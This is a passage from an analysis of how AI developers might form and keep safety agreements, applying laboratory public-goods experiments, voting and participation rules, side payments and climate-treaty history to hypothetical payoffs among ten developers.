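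The experiment tested whether groups could reach a deep agreement. Members had to give up everything they had, and the software made it impossible to break an agreement once it was reached. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, more than the largest group in the experiment, but they faced no comparable demand. Detemple and Kosfeld observe that the Paris Agreement on climate change likewise replaces formal enforcement with voluntary targets. Weakening a deep agreement may not help, however. Detemple and Kosfeld cite an experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues in which groups of ten that could choose their own minimum contribution did no better than groups whose agreements required full contributions.

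The students were also anonymous, interacted only through a screen, and could not talk to one another. AI developers can negotiate for months, so twelve companies might do better than twelve students.

### Keeping cooperation going

Larger groups also find it harder to sustain cooperation when no software enforces their commitments. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the baseline version, each player earned points at a rate of 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Players could change their choice at any moment, and games lasted a minute on average.

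The researchers kept these payoffs the same for every group size, so a threat to stop cooperating for good would deter a patient player equally well in a pair or in a group of nine. Yet across all versions of the game, players cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and only 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, while larger groups did not.

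Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the other players is 90% likely to cooperate, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 90% in a pair but 43% in a group of nine. Cooperation can therefore be a stable outcome in a large group and still be too risky for anyone to try.

In another version, players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. They cooperated much less than when they had only two choices, even though they could have built trust by starting low and raising their level. This result is discouraging for AI safety, where a developer can always test a little less or release a little sooner. But the players could see only how many others were cooperating, not who they were. Developers usually know who has released which model, so they can complain to the right company.

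### Why villages do better than the laboratory suggests

Studies of real communities give a more favourable picture of large groups. Detemple and Kosfeld cite work by Agrawal and Goyal (2001), who found that groups of 60 to 80 households were more successful at organising collective action than smaller or larger ones. Agrawal and Goyal studied communities that rely on a third party, such as a forest guard, to monitor a shared resource. A guard costs roughly the same however many households share the wage, which puts very small groups at a disadvantage. AI developers could similarly save money by sharing the cost of the same outside evaluations.

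These groups did not form at random, though. A community that manages its forest well may attract or keep more households, so its size may result from its success. Households in a village also have long histories together and many ways to put pressure on a neighbour. The finding shows that more members do not always mean less cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect 60 AI developers to do better than six.

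### A member with more at stake

Differences between members can make cooperation easier. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a common benefit to provide it alone. Suppose one of the ten developers is large enough to lose four times as much as each of the others in an accident. It then gains 4 from its own safeguard and gives up 3.5 to adopt it, so it adopts the safeguard without any agreement. The other nine each gain 1 and contribute nothing, which Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small.

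A large developer can provide some kinds of safety alone, for example by developing a better method of testing models and giving it to other developers. But it cannot test or delay a rival's model, so its own restraint cannot replace the rival's. If a single careless developer can cause a disaster, as in the assurance game described earlier, a large developer gains nothing from adopting the safeguard alone, however much it has at stake. It would have to persuade or pay the others to adopt it too.

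Differences among developers can also produce an agreement that has many members but changes what only a few of them do. Suppose the safeguard costs four of the developers 3.5 each but the other six only 0.8 each, so the six would adopt it anyway. An agreement among all ten is stable if no member has to adopt at a loss for the sake of the others. Each of the four gets 6.5. If one of them left, the other three would stop adopting, and the one that left would get only the 6 that comes from the low-cost developers. The six have no reason to leave, since the agreement costs them nothing.

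With all ten developers signed up, the agreement improves the total outcome by 26, the same gain as when only four joined. Economists who model environmental treaties among dissimilar countries have also found large stable coalitions in which the extra members contribute little. An agreement achieves more only if it also attracts parties that would give up a lot by complying.

### Disputes over who should do how much

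Unequal parties have to agree on how to divide the burden, and there may be several fair ways to do it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game about climate change that economists use to study this problem. Six players start with €40 each and have ten rounds to raise €120 between them. They keep whatever they have left if they reach the target, but risk losing it all if they don't. Even when that risk was 90%, only about half of the groups reached the target.

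In the unequal version, the six players start with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. If the group has to raise €120, equal contributions of €20 would take all of the poorest player's money and a third of the richest player's. If each player instead gave half, the poorest would pay €10 and the richest €30. Poorer and richer players can each defend in good faith the rule that costs them less, and the group may run out of time while they disagree.

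Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, played a game of this kind with rich and poor players and a 50% risk of losing everything. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target. Successful groups tended to remove the inequality during the game, and their rich players signalled early that they were willing to give more. Groups were much more likely to succeed when players could communicate.

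A more recent experiment, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, also found that groups with unequal starting sums reached their target less often, largely because they misjudged how much to contribute in the first few rounds. Richer players usually gave more money but a smaller share of what they had. When the richer player's contributions were also more productive, however, that player gave both more money and a larger share. This case may be closest to AI, since a safeguard at a company with a more capable model may well prevent more harm. Those groups also had low success rates.

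People may reject an agreement that ignores their differences even when it would make them better off. In *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014) let groups vote on agreements when some members stood to gain more from cooperation than others. Members who disliked inequality often objected to agreements that did nothing about these differences, although a rejection cost everyone money. A uniform ban on publishing model weights might fail for the same reason, because DeepSeek would lose far more from it than Anthropic.

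### Paying the reluctant developer

Parties that could not agree on any uniform rule may still reach an agreement if those that gain most from it compensate those that gain least. Economists call this compensation a side payment. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones meet the cost of complying.

Suppose nine of the ten developers are as before, but the tenth gets only 0.5 from each safeguard and would have to give up 6 to adopt its own. The nine have already agreed to adopt theirs.

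| | Tenth developer gets | Each of the nine gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth stays out | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Tenth joins without payment | −1 | 6.5 |
| Tenth joins and each of the nine pays it 0.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The tenth developer needs at least 5.5 to join, and the other nine together gain 9 if it does. Any payment between those amounts leaves everyone better off. If each of the nine pays 0.75, or 6.75 in all, the ten developers end up with the same payoff, which might also satisfy people who object to unequal outcomes.

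The nine still have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the other eight do. The arrangement can survive up to three free-riders, because six developers paying no more than 1 each can raise the 5.5. But all nine must first stay in the agreement, and the stable agreement in the earlier example had only four members. Four developers would together gain only 4 from the tenth's safeguard, which is less than the 5.5 they would have to pay for it.

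Payment also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their costs. If the nine offer 5.5 to a company with high costs, every company has an incentive to claim high costs. The nine cannot easily check these claims, because a developer knows far better than its rivals what a month's delay would cost it.

A payment that helps to reach an agreement can also help to keep it if it is made in instalments. The nine could threaten to stop paying if the tenth broke its promise. This threat would be credible because stopping would save them money, unlike the punishments Barrett studied in large groups. A single payment at the start would not help in this way, because the tenth could take it and then leave.

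### What AI developers could offer one another

Computing power is the closest substitute for money. A group of developers could supply it monthly and cut it off after a violation. But a company can use computing power to train more capable models, so rewarding safety this way might increase the danger. American export rules may also prevent US companies from offering advanced chips to a Chinese developer.

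Shared safety tools carry less of this risk, and they cost little to copy. If tools from the nine reduced the tenth developer's cost from 6 to 3, that developer would need a payment of only 2.5 to join. But the nine could not take the tools back later, so sharing them would do more to bring a developer into an agreement than to keep it there. Tools also reduce only the cost of testing and securing a model, so they would not compensate DeepSeek for the users it might lose by withholding its weights.

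Access to customers might do so. A developer with a cloud business, such as Google, could offer to sell a smaller rival's models through it for as long as the rival kept its commitments. The offer is easy to withdraw and costs the provider less than a cash payment would, but the provider may not want to help a competitor that is close behind it.

### Where the experiments resemble AI development

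The gap between Anthropic's resources and DeepSeek's resembles the differences in wealth that Tavoni and colleagues studied. Developers also differ in how much they would gain from a safety agreement, like the players in the experiment by Kube and colleagues. In both cases, the laboratory evidence suggests that the richer companies should offer early on to do more.

Cultural differences may matter less than expected. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results in a climate game even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on determined free riders. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, so the finding is only mildly encouraging for talks between American and Chinese companies that answer to different governments.

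None of these climate games includes a race. A rich player who contributes more ends up with less money but does not lose a market to a poor one, whereas a leading AI developer that accepts a heavier burden may lose its lead. Contributions in the games are also interchangeable, so rich players can make up what poor players cannot afford, but one developer's extra testing does not make another developer's model safe.

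The players in Tavoni's game also all knew that failure carried a 50% risk. AI developers disagree about the size of the risk, and this can make even a well-designed payment fail. The tenth developer in the example may value each safeguard at 0.5 because it doubts the danger. If the other nine are convinced that the danger is real, they may assume that the tenth benefits as much as they do, which would make a payment of 5 enough. They would then offer a little more than 5, and the tenth would refuse.

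## What happens when everyone must agree?

A payment can bring a reluctant developer into an agreement, and so can a unanimous participation rule, under which the agreement takes effect only when every party has joined. Unanimity can also mean a unanimous decision rule, under which a group adopts a text only when every negotiator accepts it. This gives each negotiator a veto over what the text demands.

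Negotiators can give every party a veto over the text, require every party to sign before the agreement takes effect, or do both. With only the veto, the agreement could take effect after a few parties sign. With only the signing requirement, negotiators could adopt the text by majority vote. The veto mainly affects how much the agreement requires of developers, and the signing requirement mainly affects how many join. Neither gives a developer much reason to keep its promise once the agreement is in force.

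### Nothing takes effect until all ten sign

In the earlier example of ten developers, if nine adopt the safeguard, the tenth gets 9 by staying out and only 6.5 by joining them. Now suppose nobody has to adopt the safeguard until all ten have signed. If the tenth refuses, the others do nothing, and it gets 0 instead of the 9 it would have gotten by free-riding. It therefore does better by signing and getting 6.5.

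Signing is also safe, even for a developer that doubts its rivals, because its promise takes effect only if they all sign.

An agreement can also require fewer than all ten signatures. If it requires nine, nine developers join and one stays out. A member that left would end the agreement and get nothing, while the outsider's payoff would drop from 9 to 6.5 if it joined. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) show in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* that, in a similar game, either exactly the required number joins or no agreement forms.

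| Signatures required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Only four developers joined when there was no participation rule. Simply adding such a rule could therefore more than double what the agreement achieves.

These figures assume that signatories comply. After all ten sign, each could still gain by quietly dropping the safeguard. The text could say that the agreement ends if anyone breaks it, but Barrett's work on renegotiation suggests that the other nine would overlook the violation.

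### The chance that everyone signs

A developer that would gain by signing may still not sign. Its lawyers may object to a clause, or a new chief executive may dislike the idea. If each developer is 95% likely to sign, and they decide independently, there is about a 60% chance that a group of ten will all sign. With twenty, the chance falls to about 36%. For a 90% chance that all twenty sign, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to sign.

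Requiring nine signatures out of ten would raise the chance from 60% to 91% if each developer stayed as likely to sign. But a developer that expects the other nine to sign could then stay out and get 9, so some would become less likely to sign.

### Would the other nine really give up?

A unanimous participation rule works only if developers believe that the others will abandon the agreement when one refuses. Suppose nine have signed and the tenth announces that it never will. Each of the nine gets nothing if they follow the rule and 5.5 if they go ahead without the tenth, so they would prefer to go ahead. If the tenth foresees this, it will refuse and get 9.

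Any of the remaining nine could reason the same way, since the other eight would also rather go ahead than give up. The group can keep shrinking until it reaches the stable size of four. So if the parties can always rewrite their participation rule, they may end up with the same agreement they would have reached without one.

The threat to stop if anyone refuses is credible in the assurance game, where the safeguard does no good unless all ten adopt it. If one refuses, the other nine would each lose 3.5 by going ahead, so they would stop. Hassabis set this kind of condition when he said he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Rivals will believe he would hold to it only if they think a pause with one company missing would be worth little to him. Some companies have already made less demanding commitments without everyone, as when six US companies signed the White House Accord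 without any Chinese developer.

### What the last signature is worth

A unanimous participation rule also lowers the payment needed to bring in the reluctant tenth developer from the earlier example. When it could stay out and still benefit from the other nine's safeguards, it needed a payment of 5.5. If its refusal stops the other nine as well, it gets 0 by refusing and −1 by joining, so it needs only 1.

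A payment of 1 is also much easier to raise. A single developer could pay all of it and still be 5.5 better off, so it would matter little if the other eight refused to contribute.

But the tenth developer can ask for far more than 1. Under the unanimity rule, the other nine gain a total of 58.5 if it signs and nothing if it doesn't. Without the rule, its signature was worth only 9 to them. Each of the other nine can also threaten not to sign, including those that would have signed for free. In bargaining models where parties can try to lock themselves into a demand, requiring unanimity can cause wasteful delays, which get worse as the number of parties grows. Requiring consent from all but one party is enough to remove the delays in these models.

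### Experiments on participation

People are more willing to give up a profitable agreement than the example assumes. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put students at the University of Amsterdam into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute them to a common project. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player in some groups and 0.65 in others. Players could offer to bind themselves to contribute everything, and those who offered then voted on whether to go ahead. A single vote against blocked the agreement.

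The experiment had no participation rule, and the standard theory predicted agreements of three players at the lower return and two at the higher one. But the players behaved as if everybody had to join. They approved agreements in 43% of rounds at the lower return and 60% at the higher one, and most of these agreements included all four players.

| Players who offered to join | Approved, lower return | Approved, higher return |
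|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

At the lower return, three members would have earned about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But the player who stayed out could have earned 44, and the three usually rejected the agreement. Dislike of free-riders can make the threat to abandon an agreement credible even when self-interest alone would not. The players each gave up only about 3 points by carrying out that threat, but a company that believes a safeguard prevents a disaster would give up much more.

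Being able to form an agreement also raised contributions. At the lower return, players contributed an average of 10.6 points when they could form one, compared with 5.0 when they could not.

Gerber and colleagues tested the participation rule with 196 students, who played ten rounds in groups of four. As in the lower-return version of the earlier game, each player had 20 points, and each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player in the group. In some groups, an agreement took effect only if all four players joined. In others, three were enough. A third set of groups first tried for all four and, if that failed, tried for three.

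| | All four must join | Three must join | All four, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an agreement | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| Rounds with an agreement of four | 57% | 9% | 35% |
| Rounds with an agreement of three | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

The weaker requirement did not produce more agreements. The differences in the first row are not statistically significant, but contributions were significantly lower in the groups where an agreement needed only three members. Players were less willing to join when the agreement could go ahead without them, which offset the advantage of needing fewer members. They also became less willing to join after a round in which three had joined and one had stayed out.

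Giving groups a second chance, with only three of the four players required to join, did little harm, but it did not lead to more agreements than insisting on all four. Players were less willing to join on the second attempt than players who had needed only three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players in the second attempt took the first failure as a sign that somebody intended to free-ride.

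The unanimous rule still failed in 43% of rounds, although joining carried no risk and full agreement would have raised each player's payoff from 20 to 32. If the players decided independently, each joined about 87% of the time. At that rate, ten players would all join in only about a quarter of rounds. This estimate is rough because players in the same group probably influenced one another, but it is consistent with Detemple and Kosfeld's finding that groups of twelve almost never had every member willing to join.

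### Letting the majority decide

A majority vote among those who have offered to join would prevent any one of them from blocking the others. Students in Tokyo played a game like that of Kosfeld and colleagues in groups of ten, where three members were enough for an agreement to benefit those in it. In some versions, every member had to approve the agreement. In others, the option with the most votes won, and members who had voted against it still had to comply.

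Fewer players offered to join when a vote could bind them against their will. But once some had offered, the odds that they would form an agreement were about 17 times as high as under unanimity. The two effects cancelled out, and the voting rule made no significant difference to contributions. When players were free to stay out, the largest agreement under either rule included eight of the ten players.

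Unanimity did worse when players could not opt out. In one version, the experimenters enrolled all ten players automatically, and some persistently voted to dissolve the agreement even though keeping it would have benefited everyone. A unanimous vote would have failed every time, while the plurality vote nearly always succeeded.

Gerber and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dannenberg (2011) in which members voted on a minimum contribution. The voting rule did not affect the group's total payoff, but unanimous voting produced agreements with more members and moderate minimums, while majority voting produced agreements with few members and high minimums.

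### How a veto weakens the text

A party with a veto over the text can weaken an agreement without refusing to sign it. Suppose nine developers would accept a three-month delay before each release, but the tenth would rather have no agreement than wait more than two weeks. If all ten must consent, the agreement can require a delay of at most two weeks.

The political scientist Arild Underdal concluded that where all significant parties must agree, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, 2006). He called this the law of the least ambitious program. Underdal assumed that parties pursue their own interests and will act separately if they don't agree. He accepted that arguments, side payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party.

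Adding parties weakens the text even if the newcomers are no more reluctant on average. Suppose the longest delay each developer would accept is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months. The shortest of these limits averages four months with two developers, about one month with ten, and about 17 days with twenty.

Not every party can limit a text's ambition in this way. Underdal later restricted his law to parties the agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. A developer far behind the frontier could likewise reject a text without stopping the others, unless the forum's rules gave it a veto.

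A party with a veto may also give way under pressure. In the 1980s, members of the European Community needed unanimity to limit pollution from large power plants, and Britain wanted the weakest limits. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and made concessions. This did not work for catalytic converters in small cars, because too many governments objected. The members reached an ambitious agreement on those only after the Community replaced unanimity with majority voting for such decisions.

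The order of proposals can also affect which one passes. Suppose two parties each prefer either of two texts to no agreement, but one wants the stronger text and the other the weaker. If they vote on the stronger text first, the party that wants the weaker one can safely veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the weaker text rather than nothing. If they vote on the weaker text first, the party that wants the stronger one can veto it for the same reason. A chair who favours a demanding agreement should therefore put the weaker text to the vote first.

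Once an agreement exists, a veto can protect it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could also stop the Council from lifting them. Hovi and Sprinz note that this protection depends on parties being unable to leave in practice. AI developers could not rely on it, because a company that wants weaker commitments can stop observing the ones it has.

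### When the lowest offer binds everyone

A veto may make an agreement weaker than most parties would accept, but the parties might not do more without it. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten, which found that binding everyone to the lowest offer could raise contributions.

Each unit a player contributed gave all ten players 10 points, but the cost of contributing rose with the square of the amount. A player who cared only about money would contribute 5 units when acting alone, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 50. In two versions, each member of the agreement proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them. In two others, the rules fixed what members had to contribute.

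| | Average contribution | Average number of members |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement possible | 12.3 | – |
| Members must contribute what is best for them as a group | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| Members must contribute half that amount | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Lowest proposal binds members, others stay out | 14.8 | 5.1 |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten | 22.1 | 10 |

Halving the fixed requirement did not attract more members, so it lowered contributions. More players joined when members could set the requirement themselves, probably because a player could join before knowing how many others would, then propose a low minimum if too few did.

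The lowest-offer rule also makes a high proposal safe, because a player who proposes 50 never has to contribute more than the lowest proposal. On average, players raised their proposals over time. When the rule covered everyone, some groups reached the full 50, while others stayed far below it because a few players kept making low proposals.

The least willing player held the others back, as Underdal's law predicts, since the average of 22.1 is less than half the best amount. But the players contributed much more than they did without an agreement. The smaller gain when players could stay out is less certain, because Detemple and Kosfeld cite work by Dannenberg and colleagues in which letting members choose their own minimum did not help.

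AI developers could use a similar procedure. Each could privately tell a neutral secretary the longest testing period it would accept before a release, and the secretary would announce the shortest of these as the common commitment. A developer could then offer six months without fear of waiting that long while its rivals waited one. In the experiment, however, the computer made everyone contribute at least the minimum.

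### Voting on who does how much

A veto can also help developers with different costs divide the work. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014), groups of five had to meet a contribution target that a computer would draw at random from 16 to 24 units. Each player started with 25 units of money and lost 10 if the group fell short. In some groups all players paid the same price per unit contributed, while in others three paid 1.25 and two paid 0.77.

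Some groups voted on a list of individual contributions. The vote had to be unanimous, and if ten rounds of voting failed, nobody contributed and everybody lost the 10. All eight groups with equal costs reached the target, as did seven of the eight with unequal costs. When players instead chose separately over ten rounds, two of the eight groups with equal costs and six of the eight with unequal costs succeeded in the last round. Voting therefore made little difference to the chance of success when costs were unequal.

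Unequal costs slowed the vote. Six of the eight groups with equal costs agreed within two rounds, compared with one of the eight with unequal costs. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that people can defend several ways of sharing a burden as fair.

All eight unequal groups in these votes chose contributions that left every player with the same payoff. They could have earned more in total if the two players with low costs had contributed as much as possible, but those two would then have received about 17 units each and the other three about 23. Since each player had a veto, the two had little reason to accept this plan. Feige and colleagues suggest testing whether payments between players would lead groups to choose it.

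Everyone in this game lost heavily if the vote failed, and the result was binding. Feige and colleagues caution that agreement may be harder to reach if contributions after the vote are voluntary, as they would be for AI developers.

### Consensus at Copenhagen

In the UN climate talks, nearly 200 parties work under a decision rule that gives each of them a veto. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, explains that the conference always decides by consensus and, unlike most environmental conventions, has no majority vote even as a last resort. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, writes that the parties never agreed on their rules of procedure and have worked from a draft without voting rules.

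In December 2009, a small group of countries at the Copenhagen conference negotiated an accord and brought it to the full meeting. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), some developing countries opposed it because they considered the process opaque and undemocratic. Britain and Slovenia led a proposal to hold a vote or to adopt the text with the dissenters' names in a footnote. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, reports that other countries said this was against the rules.

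After hours of argument, the Copenhagen climate conference agreed only to "take note" of the accord. Schneider (2009), reporting for Circle of Blue, counted seven objecting countries led by Tuvalu, while NRDC's *Copenhagen Accord Landslide 188-5* names Sudan, Cuba, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua. On either count, fewer than one country in twenty blocked formal adoption, but countries that supported the accord could still sign up separately. NRDC quotes a UN official as saying that taking note had the same effect as accepting the text.

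A year later in Cancún, Bolivia objected to a package that brought the accord's emissions provisions into the UN framework. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa, recorded the objection and declared the package adopted. She said that consensus "does not mean unanimity", according to a transcript in the Green Party of Canada's *Bolivia takes the floor. We cannot violate the rules we have agreed*. The parties had never agreed on a rule defining consensus, so the strength of a veto depended partly on the chair.

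Bolivia refused to endorse any document without binding emission cuts, according to The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun*. It was therefore not the least ambitious party either. Underdal's law does not cover this case, in which a party can veto a text because it finds it too weak. In AI talks, a government or company that wanted a binding pause might similarly block a text that only required testing.

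### The Montreal Protocol's threshold

Most environmental treaties require less than unanimous participation. Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer needed ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those substances in 1986. The Protocol met these conditions in time to take effect on January 1, 1989, the date set in the article.

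The consumption requirement kept small countries from holding up the treaty, since only a country or bloc with more than a third of world consumption could have blocked it alone. It also reassured countries that ratified early, because they would not have to act until most of the large consumers had joined. Gerber and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol had a similar requirement of 55 parties and 55% of 1990 emissions. By contrast, a convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic required every bordering nation to ratify, which was more practical with few parties.

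Parties to the Montreal Protocol must seek consensus when deciding whether to tighten controls on the substances it covers, but they can decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. A government that wants weaker controls therefore has a reason to bargain, because the others can outvote it. The Protocol also relied on trade sanctions, so the voting rule alone does not explain its success.

An AI agreement could take effect once its signatories controlled two-thirds of the computing power used to train frontier models. Counting computing power would prevent hundreds of small developers from blocking the agreement or bringing it into force without the leading companies. The shares would be hard to verify because the companies do not publish all of this information. A large developer could also stay out once the threshold was within reach, as players did when Gerber's groups needed only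 three members.

### When unanimity helps and when it blocks

Whether a unanimous participation rule suits AI developers depends partly on how their safeguards combine to reduce risk. If one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone, an agreement without it is worth little, so the others lose little by waiting for it to join. If each safeguard does some good on its own, waiting for the last developer can lose most of the benefit. With ten developers whose safeguards do equal good, an agreement among nine achieves 90% of the possible benefit, while a failed attempt to include all ten achieves none.

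Unanimity also requires every party to prefer the agreement to having none. The players in all of these experiments did, and some groups still failed. A developer that expects to win the race, or that doubts the danger, may prefer no agreement. A unanimity rule then lets it block the agreement for everyone unless the others can pay it enough to change its mind.

A few frontier developers that all fear the same accident could reasonably insist that every one of them join a costly commitment such as a pause. Requiring full participation would be impractical in a group of every maker of large language models, because at least one would almost certainly refuse. A veto over the text is most useful when there are few parties and failure would hurt them all, as in the game played by Feige's groups of five. With many parties, the lowest offer will probably demand little, and those willing to do more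 would need a rule that lets them proceed without the rest.

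## What do non-binding promises change?

In most of the voting experiments, a computer carried out whatever the players agreed. AI developers have to carry out their own promises, and no authority penalises them if they don't. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't themselves affect anyone's payoff and leave the sender free to act otherwise. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) observes that economists sometimes assume such talk generally leads people to good outcomes and sometimes assume it is never credible, and it rejects both views.

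A promise could change behaviour even if there is no penalty for breaking it. If several outcomes would be acceptable to everyone, it can show developers which one the others are aiming for. It can also reveal what a developer intends. Once published, it makes a breach easier to spot and gives employees and critics a standard to cite when they object. Ignoring their objections may harm the developer, in which case breaking the promise has consequences and it is no longer entirely cheap talk.

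### When a promise is worth believing

In the assurance game, where the safeguard works only if all ten developers adopt it, a developer should adopt if it thinks the chance that the other nine will do so is above 35%. Suppose each developer thinks that each rival is 85% likely to adopt, independently of the others. The chance that all nine will adopt is then 23%, so none of them adopts. If all ten announce that they will adopt, and this raises the estimate for each rival to 95%, the chance rises to 63% and they all adopt. The promises work without a penalty because a developer that expects the others to keep theirs would lose 6.5 by breaking its own.

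The same announcements achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma if developers care only about their own payoffs, because a developer does better by staying out even if it believes its rivals' promises. It also has no reason to believe them. A developer gains 1 from each rival that adopts a safeguard, whether or not it adopts one itself, so even a developer that plans to stay out will promise to adopt in the hope of encouraging the others.

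The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that promises can be uninformative even in an assurance game. In the example, a developer that holds out gets zero whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by deceiving them. But suppose it would get 1 by holding out while the other nine adopted, because the safeguard slows them down. It would still rather adopt with them and get 6.5. But if it has privately decided to hold out, perhaps because it doubts one of its rivals, it gains by persuading the others to adopt. It will therefore promise to adopt whether or not it means to.

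Non-binding promises have nonetheless helped players coordinate in laboratory games. In one version of Aumann's game, pairs mostly failed to reach the better outcome without communication, but usually reached it when one player announced a choice before making it. Behaviour seemed to change when that player chose first and announced afterwards. Aumann's reasoning may explain the difference, since a player who has already chosen to hold out can only gain by misleading the other.

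### Why talk helps even in a prisoner's dilemma

People in experiments also keep promises that they would break if they were purely self-interested. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) challenged the assumption that people tempted to break their commitments need an outside authority to enforce them. The experiments modelled a shared resource such as a fishery, where each extra boat reduces the catch of the rest. Players divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and another whose average return fell for everyone as players invested more in it.

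The researchers compared communication alone, sanctions alone, and both together, and let some groups talk repeatedly rather than once. They concluded that self-governance is possible. An earlier version of the paper cites fishers, irrigators and herders who make credible commitments without relying on external authorities. But these communities monitor their members and punish those who break their word, so they are better evidence for promises backed by the members' own sanctions than for promises alone.

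*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, and written messages raised it by 0.46. Developers mostly publish written promises, so the smaller figure may be a better guide to what those promises achieve. Private meetings between chief executives might achieve more.

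Balliet also found that communication helped larger groups more than smaller ones. This makes the poor results of Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of eight and twelve less discouraging, because those students could not talk to one another. But large groups may have had more room to improve, and they did not necessarily end up cooperating more than small ones.

A larger review, *Institutions and cooperation*, drew on six decades of research with nearly 230,000 participants. Among the features it examined, sanctions and communication increased cooperation most. It found inconsistent evidence that group size affects cooperation.

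Talking may help people understand the game, recognise who is willing to cooperate, or feel part of a group. It probably has the most effect on conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if they expect others to. Because they dislike letting others down, a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in money can be an assurance game for them. In the climate game in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped prosocial players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. The paper suggests that negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. This is of limited help if a single sceptical developer can cause an accident.

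### A known danger and an uncertain one

How well promises work also depends on whether the parties know where disaster begins. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) shows why with a game. Each of five players has five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, which they can keep or contribute to the group. Every chip contributed, of either colour, gives each player €0.05. If the group contributes 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, disaster is certain and costs each player €20. The risk falls steadily with each chip above 50 and reaches zero at 100.

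Suppose instead that everybody knew that 75 chips would prevent the disaster, and that each player promised 15. If the others kept their promises, a player who withheld one red chip would save €1 but lose €20, so each player would do best to keep its own promise. But nobody wants to give red chips to a group that will fall short. This is an assurance game, in which promises can settle what the players do.

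If the threshold could be anywhere in a range, contributing one more chip reduces the risk only slightly. The figures below apply once the group has contributed enough to reach the bottom of the range.

| Width of the range | Fall in risk from one more chip | Value to the contributor | Value to all five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | 10 percentage points | €2.05 | €10.25 |
| 20 chips | 5 percentage points | €1.05 | €5.25 |
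| 50 chips | 2 percentage points | €0.45 | €2.25 |

Contributing a red chip costs its owner €1, so a self-interested player gains by contributing one only if the range is narrower than about 21 chips. The range in the actual game is 50, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about a tipping point is below a certain level and fails when it is above that level. Their results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near that level. A small improvement in knowledge could therefore make a great difference to an agreement, but only if the parties' uncertainty is already close to that level.

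*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews other experiments of this kind. Groups that know the threshold generally coordinate well enough to avoid disaster, while groups that face an uncertain one almost always fail. Players who know the threshold also contribute about as much as they propose and pledge. Players who don't know it pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge, but they still cooperate more than players who face no threshold.

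### Reviewing the promises

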